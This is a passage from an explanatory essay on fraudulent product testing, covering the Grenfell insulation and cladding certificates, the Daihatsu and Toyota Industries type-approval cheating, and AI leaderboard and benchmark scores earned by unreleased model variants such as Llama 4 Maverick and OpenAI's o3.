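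BBA also left the date of the 2005 test off the certificate. The date would not have revealed the change of foam, but it might have prompted a reader to ask whether the product was still the same. The certificate also described the wall vaguely. BBA's draft had mentioned blockwork, but Heath suggested "non-combustible substrate" because "it might allow us a little spin in the future". This wording hid that Kingspan had no successful test on a steel frame.

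Meredith had worried that BBA would examine the test data closely if Kingspan slipped them in at the last minute. But BBA copied Kingspan's proposed text word for word, including the statement that "the product" met the criteria. For the Class 0 rating, BBA had only tests of other products, made between 1991 and 2003. Anyone who wanted to use K15 above 18 metres was to seek advice from the certificate holder, Kingspan, which could then recommend its own board.

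In December 2008 BBA proposed adding to the certificate that the test covered one specific construction on masonry walls. Heath sent the proposal to his colleagues in March with the instruction "Let the file gather dust, guys". The amended certificate seems to have appeared only in July 2013. That December a third version made clear that any other combination of materials would need a separate test.

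In May 2009 Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building inspectors, relied on the BBA certificate to certify that K15 "can be considered a material of limited combustibility". It had received no fire test data. The assessor, David Jones, had no training in fire testing and worked in Herefordshire, which had no buildings over 18 metres. LABC assured him that he could accept the BBA certificate without checking the evidence for it. Both certificates depended on what Kingspan had supplied, though a builder may have seen them as independent confirmation. Heath then ordered an end to fire testing of K15, and Kingspan relied on the LABC certificate until it lapsed in 2012.

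BBA's contract with Arconic, which made the cladding on Grenfell Tower, contained a similar notification clause. Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE panels had a polyethylene core between thin sheets of aluminium, and a fabricator could either rivet them flat or fold them into box-shaped cassettes. In 2011 the riveted form achieved class B on the European fire scale, while the cassette form was class E, three grades lower. Arconic did not tell BBA about the cassette result, and the certificate gave the panels' rating as class B. Arconic later argued that the certificate said only that the panels were capable of class B. The inquiry called Arconic's arguments "wholly unrealistic", since builders use a certificate to learn how a product will perform, including how that varies with its form, rather than the best result it ever achieved.

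BBA also closed a review of the Reynobond certificate in 2015 although Arconic had failed to supply the information it asked for. A BBA employee told the inquiry that this was common. In August 2017, weeks after the fire, BBA reissued the certificate with the polyethylene-cored panel still in class B. It learned of the cassette test only in November 2018, from an expert's report to the inquiry, and then suspended the certificate.

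### A trial board under the K15 name

In October 2013 Wintech met Kingspan, which promised steel-frame test results within six months. Wintech warned that it would publicise its concerns if the results did not arrive. NHBC, the largest private building inspector in the country, was also asking for evidence. Kingspan returned to BRE to test a wall in January 2014, but the wall failed, and nobody could establish for the inquiry whether it had contained the K15 then on sale.

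After that failure, the staff involved did not think any version of K15 they had could pass, including the one on sale, so they made trial boards. The K15 on the market had perforated foil 25 microns thick. The March test used foam expanded with a different agent, known as solstice, behind thicker foil with no holes. That wall also failed when flames rose over the rig. Kingspan complained and told BRE it was consulting lawyers. BRE refused to classify the wall but issued a test report, which later supported many desktop assessments (judgements on paper that an untested wall would meet the criteria).

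On 7 July 2014 a wall with terracotta tiles and another solstice-blown board met the criteria. The board, which Kingspan never sold, had 50-micron foil perforated on one side only. The inquiry saw evidence that Meredith had arranged for someone to remove "trial" labels from the boards, and he agreed that the purpose might have been to keep BRE from noticing. BRE's reports referred to the board only as K15.

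Within weeks, Kingspan used the result to promote standard K15. Meredith did not deny that this was deliberate. Rochefort and two other managers said they had not known, although they admitted knowing that the tested board was a trial version. The inquiry did not believe their denial. In October 2020, during the inquiry, Kingspan withdrew both the 2005 and the July 2014 test reports.

A wall with new-technology K15 met the criteria in March 2015. This showed that the ordinary board could form part of a successful system, as Kingspan says today, but the company had been selling it for more than eight years by then. The result also did not apply to buildings whose walls differed from the one tested.

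### Celotex and the magnesium oxide boards

Celotex made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower. Its RS5000 board was the existing FR5000 under a new name, made of polyisocyanurate foam, which also burns. The company wanted to compete with K15 on high-rise buildings and gave the project to Jonathan Roper, a business graduate who had joined straight from university in 2012. In November 2013 he told his manager, Paul Evans, that the product realistically should not go behind most cladding panels because it would burn in a fire. He also thought that selling it only for the wall tested would require "a complete re-education of the market", because Kingspan had taught customers to expect something else.

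The first test, on 14 February 2014, failed when flames rose over the rig after 26 minutes. For the second, on 2 May, Celotex thickened most of the outer panels from 8mm to 12mm and narrowed the gaps between them. It also added 6mm boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, in two places where failure is assessed under BR 135. One layer covered the area of the upper temperature sensors, to help keep them below 600°C. The other, at the top of the rig, gave the fire barriers a firm surface to expand against, which helped keep flames from escaping. Thinner panels over the boards kept the surface nearly level. The wall met the BR 135 criteria in this second test.

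Celotex commissioned no new drawings before the second test, and those it ordered at the end of June omitted the magnesium oxide boards. Slides for its senior managers in May listed the boards. Roper said Evans then asked for another set, for general use, that mentioned neither the boards nor the February failure. Evans said he did not remember this, but the inquiry had little doubt that Roper made the second set on instruction.

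When Celotex launched RS5000 in August 2014, it advertised the board as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18m in height". In its guide for designers, Celotex added that the classification applied only to the system as tested. But its list of that system's components left out the magnesium oxide boards, so even a designer who followed the list exactly would have built a wall that nobody had tested.

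The description of the wall tested with RS5000 was incomplete, whereas K15's foam itself had changed. A reserve sample of RS5000 would have matched the boards on sale, and a rule requiring notice of product changes would not have covered the extra magnesium oxide boards in the test wall. Debbie Berger, who took over the product in October 2014, learned of the magnesium oxide from a colleague and wrote "WTF?" beside a diagram in her copy of the test report, but she did not raise it with anyone else.

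Celotex had also been careless, and possibly dishonest, with other evidence. By 2009 it was measuring its foam's insulating performance several times a day and declaring only the most favourable reading. In August 2012 it changed an ingredient of FR5000 on one of its two production lines without telling BBA, which had expressly warned it to report such changes.

### What the test house knew

The inquiry found that Clark, who ran both Celotex tests for BRE, had known about the magnesium oxide boards and had deliberately left them out of BRE's report. Clark said he had known only about the thicker panels, but Roper and his colleague Jamie Hayes remembered discussing the boards with him. The man who built the rig said nobody had told him to hide them. The panels covering the boards were ruby red, unlike the rest, and Clark had signed for their delivery. During the test, a camera on his head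 recorded him remarking on the effect "now that the board is there".

The inquiry considered an innocent explanation, that Clark wrote his description from the old drawings, but thought it less likely. It found no evidence that he stood to gain personally. It thought BRE had grown too close to its customers and had sacrificed its independence for "financial sustainability".

BRE already had checks that could have exposed the omission:

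- The project officer was supposed to compare the finished rig with the drawings and ask for new ones if they differed. The only drawings BRE had were of the February rig.
- Staff were supposed to check every component and take samples where necessary. BRE had forms for this, but Clark said that they were not normally used, and BRE produced no completed checklist for the May test.
- The senior colleague who signed the report was expected to check its photographs and drawings. One photograph showed the red band across the rig, and another showed white boards behind it as workers took the wall apart.

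Two colleagues reviewed the report, and neither asked about the photographs. Celotex had noticed the second photograph and asked BRE to remove it. BRE left it in, and Celotex decided not to insist, because BRE might then correct the description too. Few customers would have seen it, since Celotex did not normally release full test reports. It gave some clients an abridged version of the shorter classification report, with no photographs or diagrams.

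If the inquiry is right about Clark, someone else needed to carry out these checks. A reviewer with the delivery notes could have asked why 8mm panels had arrived for a wall that Celotex described as having 12mm ones. The K15 trial board would have been harder to catch, because a rig can match its drawings even when the board labelled K15 is not the one on sale. BRE would have needed to compare the July 2014 sample, which had perforations on one face, with an ordinary K15 board from a builders' merchant, which would have had them on both.

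### Kingspan's admissions and defence

In its public statement on the inquiry, Kingspan accepts that it should have replaced the 2005 test with a test of new-technology K15, and should have made clear that the March and July 2014 tests used research variants. It also accepts that early BBA and LABC certificates were "capable of being misunderstood" and that it should have alerted both bodies. It has apologised for emails it calls "utterly unacceptable", and says a law firm confirmed in 2024 that the company had carried out all the recommendations of an independent review.

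The test record is more serious than these admissions suggest. By June 2008 Kingspan had tested the new foam in four walls and none had met the criteria, so it had more to disclose than the lack of a retest. The inquiry found that the company had shown "deeply entrenched and persistent dishonesty". Kingspan attributes the failings to part of its UK insulation business and says they did not reflect how the wider group behaves.

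Kingspan's main defence is the inquiry's Phase 1 finding that "the principal reason" for the fire's rapid spread at Grenfell was the aluminium cladding with its polyethylene core, which Kingspan did not make. It adds that the final report found the type of insulation, combustible or not, to be immaterial. K15 made up about 5% of the insulation bought for the tower, and contractors used it without Kingspan's knowledge. This is a substantial answer to anyone who blames K15 for the deaths at Grenfell, but it does not help the owners of other towers, who bought K15 on the strength of fire tests of a different board. Kingspan says it has received enquiries about some 170 projects where builders may have used K15, and knows of only a small number that needed repair work.

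### Reform of the rules for construction products

The British government published its response to the inquiry in February 2025, together with a first set of proposals on construction products. It says in its guidance *National regulation* that it is acting on all 58 of the inquiry's recommendations. On 25 February 2026 the housing ministry, MHCLG, published its *Construction Products Reform White Paper*, which sets out plans covering testing and certification, product information and enforcement.

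The white paper's foreword includes a promise to make testing and certifying bodies "act in the public interest, with penalties for those who do not", as quoted in *Construction products regulatory reforms* (2026) by the law firm Mills & Reeve. These penalties would apply to bodies in the position of BRE and BBA, whose failings the inquiry described alongside the manufacturers'. The ministry also proposes a risk-based general safety requirement that would bring every construction product under regulation, according to *Construction Products Reform White Paper published*, a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG.

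None of this was law when the plans appeared. MHCLG's *Consultation on the General Safety Requirement for Construction Products* (2026), which closed on 20 May, set out the ministry's aim to introduce regulations for that requirement by the end of 2026 and bring them into force in late 2027. The wider regime needs an Act of Parliament as well as regulations, and depends on parliamentary time, according to *Consultation open on Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) by the fire safety body FPA. On the ministry's timetable, the general safety requirement could not oblige manufacturers to report a changed formulation or disclose a failed test before late 2027.

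## 2023 to 2024: cars and engines prepared specially for type approval

Type-approval tests for vehicles, like BRE's fire tests, depend on the manufacturer supplying a genuine example of what it sells. In April 2023 Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, admitted that its staff had altered the doors of cars for crash tests. In January 2024 a committee investigating Toyota Industries, which builds forklifts and develops diesel engines for Toyota, reported that engineers had measured the power of car engines while they were running software that customers did not get. Most of the cars and car engines met the standards in later checks, but several industrial engines and a small truck did not.

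### How production checks tie the factory to the approved type

Conformity of production begins before the authority grants an approval. Annex IV of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) requires an initial assessment of whether the manufacturer can build every unit to the approved type. The authority may accept a quality management certificate such as ISO 9001 as sufficient evidence if it covers the product. The authority and the manufacturer also agree the control plan for each approval. The manufacturer must keep its test results for up to ten years and analyse them to make sure the product stays stable. If a set of samples fails, the manufacturer must test more samples and correct the production process.

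During periodic audits, an inspector checks the test and production records and may choose units at random for testing in the manufacturer's laboratory or at a technical service. If the inspector finds the controls unsatisfactory, they must send samples to a technical service. In Britain, VCA agrees the date and programme of each visit with the manufacturer beforehand, and a visit lasts one or two days. A serious finding can lead to an immediate request to stop production.

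Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, switched to unannounced inspections after a scandal that began in 2017, in which firms had ordered unqualified staff off the final inspection line on the days officials came, according to MLIT's *自動車の型式指定に係る不正行為の防止に向けた検討会 とりまとめ* (2024), the report of an expert panel on type approval fraud.

All these procedures compare the factory's output with the approved type. If the company altered the test car, the factory can follow its control plan exactly and still build cars whose performance nobody has tested, unless the plan repeats the same test on ordinary cars. Factories seldom do this with crash tests.

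### Daihatsu's doors and airbags

Daihatsu developed some models for Toyota and put them through the certification tests. Toyota then applied for approval and sold them under its own name. In April 2023 a whistleblower inside Daihatsu reported that staff had tampered with side-impact tests. Daihatsu confirmed the report after interviewing the departments involved, inspecting vehicles and checking its design-change records (Daihatsu, 2023). On four models for overseas markets, staff had modified the front-door lining. According to The Drive, Daihatsu cut notches into the crash-test cars to make them perform better.

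Daihatsu had sold 88,123 of the affected cars by the end of March. Of these, 76,289 were the Toyota Yaris Ativ and the rest were the Perodua Axia, a Malaysian model. The other two affected models were not yet in production. Daihatsu informed the certification authorities, and shipments stopped in the countries that had approved the cars. When Daihatsu repeated the tests in-house with proper parts, the cars passed.

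In May Daihatsu disclosed a different problem with two hybrids, the Toyota Raize and its own Rocky. It should have submitted results for a driver's-side pole collision, but had submitted passenger's-side data labelled as the driver's. Five days after the announcement, it crashed the driver's side of a Raize into a pole at 32 km/h. The car met every limit, though Toyota's *Results of a Collision Test Conducted on the Driver's Side* (2023) said that the authority had not confirmed the result.

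On 20 December 2023, an independent committee reported 174 more irregularities at Daihatsu, in 25 categories of test. They affected 64 models and three engines, some of them out of production. Toyota was selling 22 of those models, according to its *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), which counted only applications for Japanese approval, reported 142 cases in 46 models, including every model that Daihatsu was then making or developing (*ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について*, 2023).

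Ministry inspectors went to Daihatsu the next day and stayed until 9 January. They found 14 cases that the company had not reported, including nine in which staff had modified the test vehicle, according to MLIT's *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に関する国土交通省の対応について* (2024).

Many of the cases were false paperwork, such as recording brake tests as correct when they had been run at the wrong speed or tyre pressure. Others involved a test sample that differed from the product. Daihatsu tested airbags in three groups of vehicles with a control unit other than the production one. MLIT's panel describes crash tests in which staff had set the airbag to go off on a timer, although in a customer's car a sensor has to detect the collision. A test with a timer can show that the airbag protects the dummy if it inflates at the right moment, but not whether the car's own sensor and control unit would inflate it then, or at all.

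The committee blamed rigid development schedules that left no time to deal with a failed test. Its chair, Makoto Kaiami, summed up the attitude as "No failure can be forgiven" (AFP, *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*). Managers knew too little about certification to help staff who raised problems. Few people outside the small specialist teams understood the work well enough to check it, and the committee concluded that nobody would detect cheating.

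Fortune (2023) reported that the oldest irregularities dated from 1989 and that cases became more frequent from 2014. Toyota had been taking more models from other companies since 2013, and said it regretted that this might have burdened Daihatsu. The extra work may explain the increase, but it does not explain the earlier cases.

### Engine power at Toyota Industries

Toyota Industries developed three diesel engines that Toyota used in ten vehicle models worldwide, including the Hilux pickup and the Land Cruiser 300. Applicants for Japanese type approval must state the engine's maximum power, measured on an engine with the same structure and performance as production engines. With the approval body's agreement, Toyota Industries ran these tests itself with no official present. For the tests, its engineers altered the control software to change how much fuel was injected at certain engine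 speeds, including the speed at which power is highest. These findings come from the *調査報告書* (2024) of Toyota Industries' special investigation committee.

European rules accept a measured power within 2% of the declared figure. The engineers believed Japanese rules allowed no shortfall, so an engine could fail because of ordinary variation between parts. They also feared an uneven torque curve would raise questions in meetings at Toyota. They knew the change was improper, but told the committee that they had confirmed during development that the engines were within 2%. They did not think they were misrepresenting the engine, and colleagues had long done the same.

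The factory's routine checks partly support them. The committee found no sign that anyone had altered the software for those checks on car engines, and the engines' maximum power was always within the shipping limit. But that limit is 5% either side of the declared value, so an engine 4% below the declared value would pass the check and still be outside the 2% tolerance.

Toyota suspended shipments of the ten models on 29 January 2024, the day the committee reported. Toyota (2024) said it had rechecked engines from the factory and found that they met the output standard. On 27 February MLIT announced that it would lift the suspension of engine shipments, and Toyota (2024) scheduled its last idle production lines in Japan to restart on 4 March.

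### Forklift engines and the factory's own checks

The investigation had started with engines for forklifts and construction machines, after the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked in late 2020 about old durability data. In a durability test, technicians run an engine for a set number of hours and measure how much its emissions rise with wear. The authority adds this rise to the emissions of a new engine and compares the total with the legal limit.

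Engineers tested the 1KD, a three-litre forklift diesel, with altered software in both the durability test and the official emissions test. They had a technical reason for part of this, because they thought the test bench could not follow the required cycle with the production software, but they did not check whether the change affected emissions. The official test also used a variant of the engine for other kinds of industrial machine. The company never put that variant into production and sold only the forklift variant.

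The company was short of time because, at a vice-president's request, it had moved the start of production for the United States forward by a year, to May 2013. By April 2013 technical faults had spoiled two durability runs, and the group manager emailed a superior to ask what to do. The superior deliberately did not reply, and later told the committee that they could not meet the date without breaking some rule and that it would have been awkward to put such an instruction in writing. The group manager then calculated the figures from estimated data. The company submitted them to EPA and used the same data for its Japanese approval.

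MLIT's panel wrote that it had seen no case in which managers took the lead, for example by instructing staff to cheat. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's report. In the car engine tests, a team leader and a group manager instructed the engineers to change the fuel injection or approved the change.

The factory should have noticed the 1KD's excess particulates, since its quality department regularly measured the emissions of engines taken off the production line. But the engineers who had altered the test software also supplied the software for these checks. Nobody in the quality department understood the settings, and the department used the software without examining it. On another forklift diesel, the 1ZS, the altered software made the particulate readings too low, and on a construction-machine engine it did the same for nitrogen oxides. Until 2019 technicians also based the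 1KD's test cycle on a maximum speed of 2,200 revolutions per minute, although the correct speed was about 2,500 and the engine emitted more particulates at higher speeds.

The pass mark was also wrong. It depended on the legal limit minus the expected rise in emissions with wear, and the faulty durability test had underestimated that rise. Suppose the limit is 100 and emissions actually rise by 30, so the pass mark should be 70. If the company has declared a rise of only 10, the factory will pass any new engine that measures up to 90, and the worst of them will reach 120 in use.

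When Toyota Industries repeated the durability test on the 1KD engine, particulate emissions exceeded the limit after 500 hours on one test cycle and after 1,000 on the other. The company notified MLIT of a recall in April 2023. In all, three of its industrial engines failed to meet the emissions rules, and MLIT revoked the approvals of five.

### Why a mismatch does not prove a failure

Nobody had measured how the production cars differed from the modified ones (D in the earlier formula), so the original tests provided no evidence of whether the cars on sale complied.

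Daihatsu's own checks found nothing wrong in 141 of the ministry's original 142 cases, and TÜV Rheinland Japan, an outside testing body, confirmed that the methods and results of those checks were valid. In the remaining case, the doors of the Daihatsu Cast, which Toyota sold as the Pixis Joy, might not meet the rule on unlocking after a side impact. Neither Daihatsu nor Toyota knew of any accident connected with the falsified tests.

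MLIT did not rely on these checks, and told Daihatsu not to resume shipments until the ministry had confirmed that each current model complied. In January 2024 it revoked the approvals of a small truck sold as the Daihatsu Gran Max, Toyota Town Ace and Mazda Bongo, because Daihatsu had tested modified vehicles. Official tests later showed that the truck also failed the standard for fuel leaks in rear-end collisions. Daihatsu's review had missed this, naming only the Cast and Pixis Joy as possible failures.

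MLIT also ordered 85 vehicle and parts makers to look for similar cases, and five more companies reported cases in May 2024. Mazda had rewritten engine control software for power tests. Toyota had used a timer to fire airbags, and ministry inspectors found that it had also used non-production door parts in a side-impact test. Toyota later said MLIT had confirmed that the models it had stopped producing or shipping, including the Yaris Cross and the Noah, were compliant.

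Most of these suspensions halted production of cars that were within the rules, as the companies could fairly point out. But when a regulator first learns that the test car was different, it cannot tell those cars from the truck with the leaking fuel system.

### How many cars an inspector needs to buy

If a share f of the units on sale deviates from what the authority approved, the chance that n randomly chosen units include at least one deviating unit is

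1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of cars deviate, an inspector who buys ten has a 9.6% chance of finding at least one that does, and would need to buy 299 to raise that chance to 95%. If 10% deviate, 29 cars are enough. When the test car was specially prepared, every car from the factory lacks the special feature, so f, the fraction of cars that deviate, is 1, and any car bought from a dealer will differ from the one tested.

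Comparing a production car with its approved specification can show that the factory has departed from the specification, but it can miss a specially prepared test car. MLIT found that Daihatsu's modified test vehicles differed from the vehicles in its applications, so an ordinary production car could have matched the approved documents perfectly. Buying more production cars does not help if inspectors compare them all with the same misleading record. To find the notches, an inspector would have needed the wrecked test car or reliable photographs of it. Photographs can also mislead. In a steering-wheel impact test, Toyota used a wheel of a different specification from the one selected and put a picture of the selected wheel in the report.

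The inspector can also repeat the test on the car from the dealer. This shows whether customers' cars comply, which matters most to them, but a pass would not reveal that anyone had tampered with the original test car. Repeating a crash test is expensive because it destroys the car, while repeating an engine power test is cheaper.

The best way to get a test car is to buy it without telling the manufacturer, who then has no chance to prepare it. An inspector who takes an engine from the production line may still test it on the company's bench with the company's inspection software. According to MLIT's panel, EPA tests randomly chosen new cars and cars already in use after it has certified them, and authorities in EU countries check vehicles in use.

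### Software numbers under UN Regulation 156

Two engine control units with different software look identical, whereas a notch in a door lining is visible once someone removes the lining. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, links vehicle approvals to software versions. It applies to road and farm vehicles whose software can be updated, and requires manufacturers to have an approved system for managing updates.

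Under the regulation, a manufacturer can assign an identification number, called an RXSWIN, to the software relevant to a particular approval. The X stands for the number of the UN regulation, so the steering software approved under Regulation 79 has an R79SWIN. If a change to that software requires an extended or new approval, the manufacturer must also change the number. An inspector can read the number through the vehicle's diagnostic port and compare it with the approval. A manufacturer that does not store an RXSWIN on the vehicle must instead declare to the authority which software versions belong to which approval. Manufacturers also keep a register of the software versions covered by each number, with data such as hashes for checking that a copy is intact.

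These numbers are most useful for detecting changes to a car's software after approval. They might not have exposed the power tests at Toyota Industries. The manufacturer assigns the RXSWIN, so an engineer could alter the fuel settings on a test engine without changing the number. To catch this, the tester would have to check the software installed on both the test engine and a production vehicle against the register. The regulation also does not cover forklifts.

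### Japan's new rules

Japan had tightened its oversight after each of several earlier scandals. After Mitsubishi Motors manipulated fuel economy data, for example, officials began in 2016 to check vehicles taken from production lines during audits. The panel that MLIT set up in April 2024 concluded that company leaders had still not taken type approval seriously. It proposed stronger internal controls and tests of approved models taken from the production line.

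The ministry amended its regulations on 31 March 2025 (MLIT, *自動車等の型式指定申請における不正行為に対応する関係法令を整備します*, 2025). Since 1 April 2025, a company that has received a correction order, as Daihatsu, Toyota Industries and Toyota did, has had to show at its next application that it has taken steps to prevent a repeat. Since 1 April 2026, vehicle manufacturers have also had to test production vehicles after approval and report to the ministry whether they comply, and applicants have had to describe their internal controls for preventing misconduct in their applications.

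Routine tests of production vehicles address the main gap in the Daihatsu cases, where the crash tests covered only the prepared cars. But the manufacturer performs these tests itself, and Toyota Industries used altered software when it checked its own forklift engines. The new duty will therefore work better if officials sometimes choose the vehicle and verify its software themselves. The panel suggested basing the frequency of monitoring on each company's record, with fewer checks for firms whose internal controls work well.

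It also discussed sales-based financial penalties and a temporary ban on new applications, and left both for further study. It noted that production stoppages had already cost the companies heavily and that a ban could also hurt parts suppliers and dealers who had done nothing wrong.

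## 2024 to 2026: benchmark and leaderboard scores earned by unreleased AI models

Developers can publish AI benchmark scores without official approval. In April 2025 Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a rating earned by an unreleased variant. OpenAI's o3 scored far lower at its release that month than in a preview four months earlier. In September 2024 a start-up's published model files gave worse answers than its private service. In each case, outsiders measured the difference by testing the publicly available version.

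### From votes to a rating

LMArena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. In each comparison, called a battle, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

Counting wins alone would be unfair to a model that had met strong opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry method, which statisticians also apply to sports. It gives each model a positive strength π and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

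πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, and the site converts them into points. A model that leads another by d points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their battles, excluding ties. That is about 64% for a 100-point lead and about 52% for a 17-point lead. Two models that never meet can still be compared if they are linked through shared opponents. Ratings reflect visitors' preferences, which may depend on an answer's tone or layout as well as its content.

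### Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025

Meta released the weights of two models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. A bullet point at the top of its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), credited Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is an older rating system whose name people still use for Arena's points.) The score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

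Meta had disclosed that a special version earned the rating, and the leaderboard entry was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". But the disclosure came at the end of a sentence about Maverick's performance relative to its cost, and readers could easily think the whole sentence described one product. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reported that Maverick was in second place, then added a correction saying he had missed the disclosure. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* accepts that Meta labelled the model correctly, but objects that Meta did not point out that the results did not apply to the freely available version.

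People who tried the released model noticed that it behaved very differently from the one on LMArena, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended. *Llama 4*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, criticised Meta for withholding the model behind its main marketing result. On 7 April Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, wrote that quality varied because the companies hosting the models needed several days to set them up properly, and denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions. Faulty hosting does not explain the difference from the leaderboard, where people had voted on another model, although it can make a model worse, and Willison got gibberish from Scout through one service. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions and that the LMArena version was optimised for chat.

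LMArena said in a statement on 8 April that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 battles for the public to examine, promised to rate the downloadable version, and said it would update its policies. According to heise online, the existing rules had not expressly prohibited customised models.

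The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes how the experimental Maverick consistently gave longer answers in the published battles, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena applied "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth, so presentation explained part of its high ranking.

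The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* gives its full name as Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct and lists older models that ranked above it, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The drop of 30 places probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores. *Llama 4 Maverick*, from the research group Epoch AI, places the released model 15th of 101 at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. The released model was respectable, but customers who chose Maverick because it had ranked second got a different version from the one that earned that rank.

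In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This goes beyond Meta's disclosure, which concerned one leaderboard. If LeCun is right, perhaps no single model, released or unreleased, achieved all the published scores.

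### Private variants on the leaderboard

Meta had tested many other variants on the site before the launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

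LMArena let developers enter unreleased models under code names, see the results privately and withdraw the models. To count these entries, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

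A developer that tests many variants of a model can publish the best score and withhold the rest. Singh and colleagues tried to measure how much this helps with a computer simulation, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures. In a summary box, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text, testing 20 raises it by only about 50.

They also experimented on the site itself by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that the copies were the same. One was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They then entered two different candidates for a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

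Private entries also give the developer more data, because it receives the prompts that visitors send to its models. By running three variants instead of one, the researchers raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. To test the effect of this data, they trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Without any Arena data, the model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from the site. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the training had helped with questions like the Arena's without making the model better in general.

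Arena disputed much of this, saying that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many as the system had room for. Large companies entered more because they built more, it said, and Cohere itself had tested nine since January, counting image models. Arena also objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores unrelated to the real site. It calculated that testing 50 variants raises the best score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It said the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, and that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. The last objection is fair, although the researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the human rankings.

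Arena also defended the practice itself, arguing that early testing helps companies find the variant people like best and that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model".

### The best of 27 equally good variants

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants. Each receives a limited number of votes, so its score differs from its true level by a random error. Assume these errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ.

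The best score is less than 2σ too high only if all 27 scores are. The probability of this is 0.977 for one variant and 0.977²⁷, or about 54%, for all of them, which leaves a 46% chance that the best score is more than 2σ too high. On average, the best of 27 scores is 2.0σ above its true level. The average is 0.56σ for two variants, 1.54σ for ten and 2.25σ for 50, so the first few extra variants add the most.

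The 95% margins of error on the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B were about ±21 points, which makes the standard error (σ) about 11 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high. Arena's estimate of 11 points for 50 variants implies a σ of about 5, as one would expect with more votes. At that σ, the best of 27 variants would score about 10 points too high. Both results are far below the 100 points in the paper's summary box.

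With σ at 11, two identical models will differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so the experiment does not show that the ratings are less reliable than their stated margins. But 17 points were enough to pass four competitors, so a developer who is allowed to discard a score can turn ordinary noise into a higher rank.

Variants also differ in quality, and Arena is right that picking the best can bring an improvement. If the variants' true scores vary with standard deviation τ, the best of 27 should score about 2.0 × √(σ² + τ²) above the average variant. Only a share τ² / (σ² + τ²) of that lead is real. When σ and τ are both 10 points, the winner scores 28 points above average, but its true score is only 14 points above average. Customers get that 14-point improvement only if the company releases the winner.

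Readers could allow for the luck if the site published all 27 scores, much as FDA makes generic drug companies report all their bioequivalence studies on a formulation. Luck alone is unlikely to explain why the released Maverick ranked 30 places below the experimental one, since 38 points spanned only nine places in the experiment with the larger Aya model. The special tuning for chat is a more plausible main cause.

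### OpenAI's o3 in preview and on sale

In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. The company reported that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems developed by Epoch AI, while most rival models solved around 2%. The released o3 scored closer to 10% in results that Epoch published on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

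BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports three possible reasons Epoch suggested for the gap. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its attempts) or more computing power for each answer. It might also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The different problem sets probably do not explain the whole gap. A score of a quarter on 180 problems means 45 solved, and a tenth on 290 means 29. If the later set included the earlier 180, the released model solved at most about 29 of them in Epoch's test. OpenAI's announcement also included a second, much lower score of 10% or less, so the run's settings may explain much of the gap.

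ARC Prize, a non-profit, had tested the December model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. When OpenAI released o3, it confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was different from the one tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) calls the earlier model o3-preview and gives scores for both on the same non-public set of puzzles.

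| Model | Computing or reasoning setting | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|
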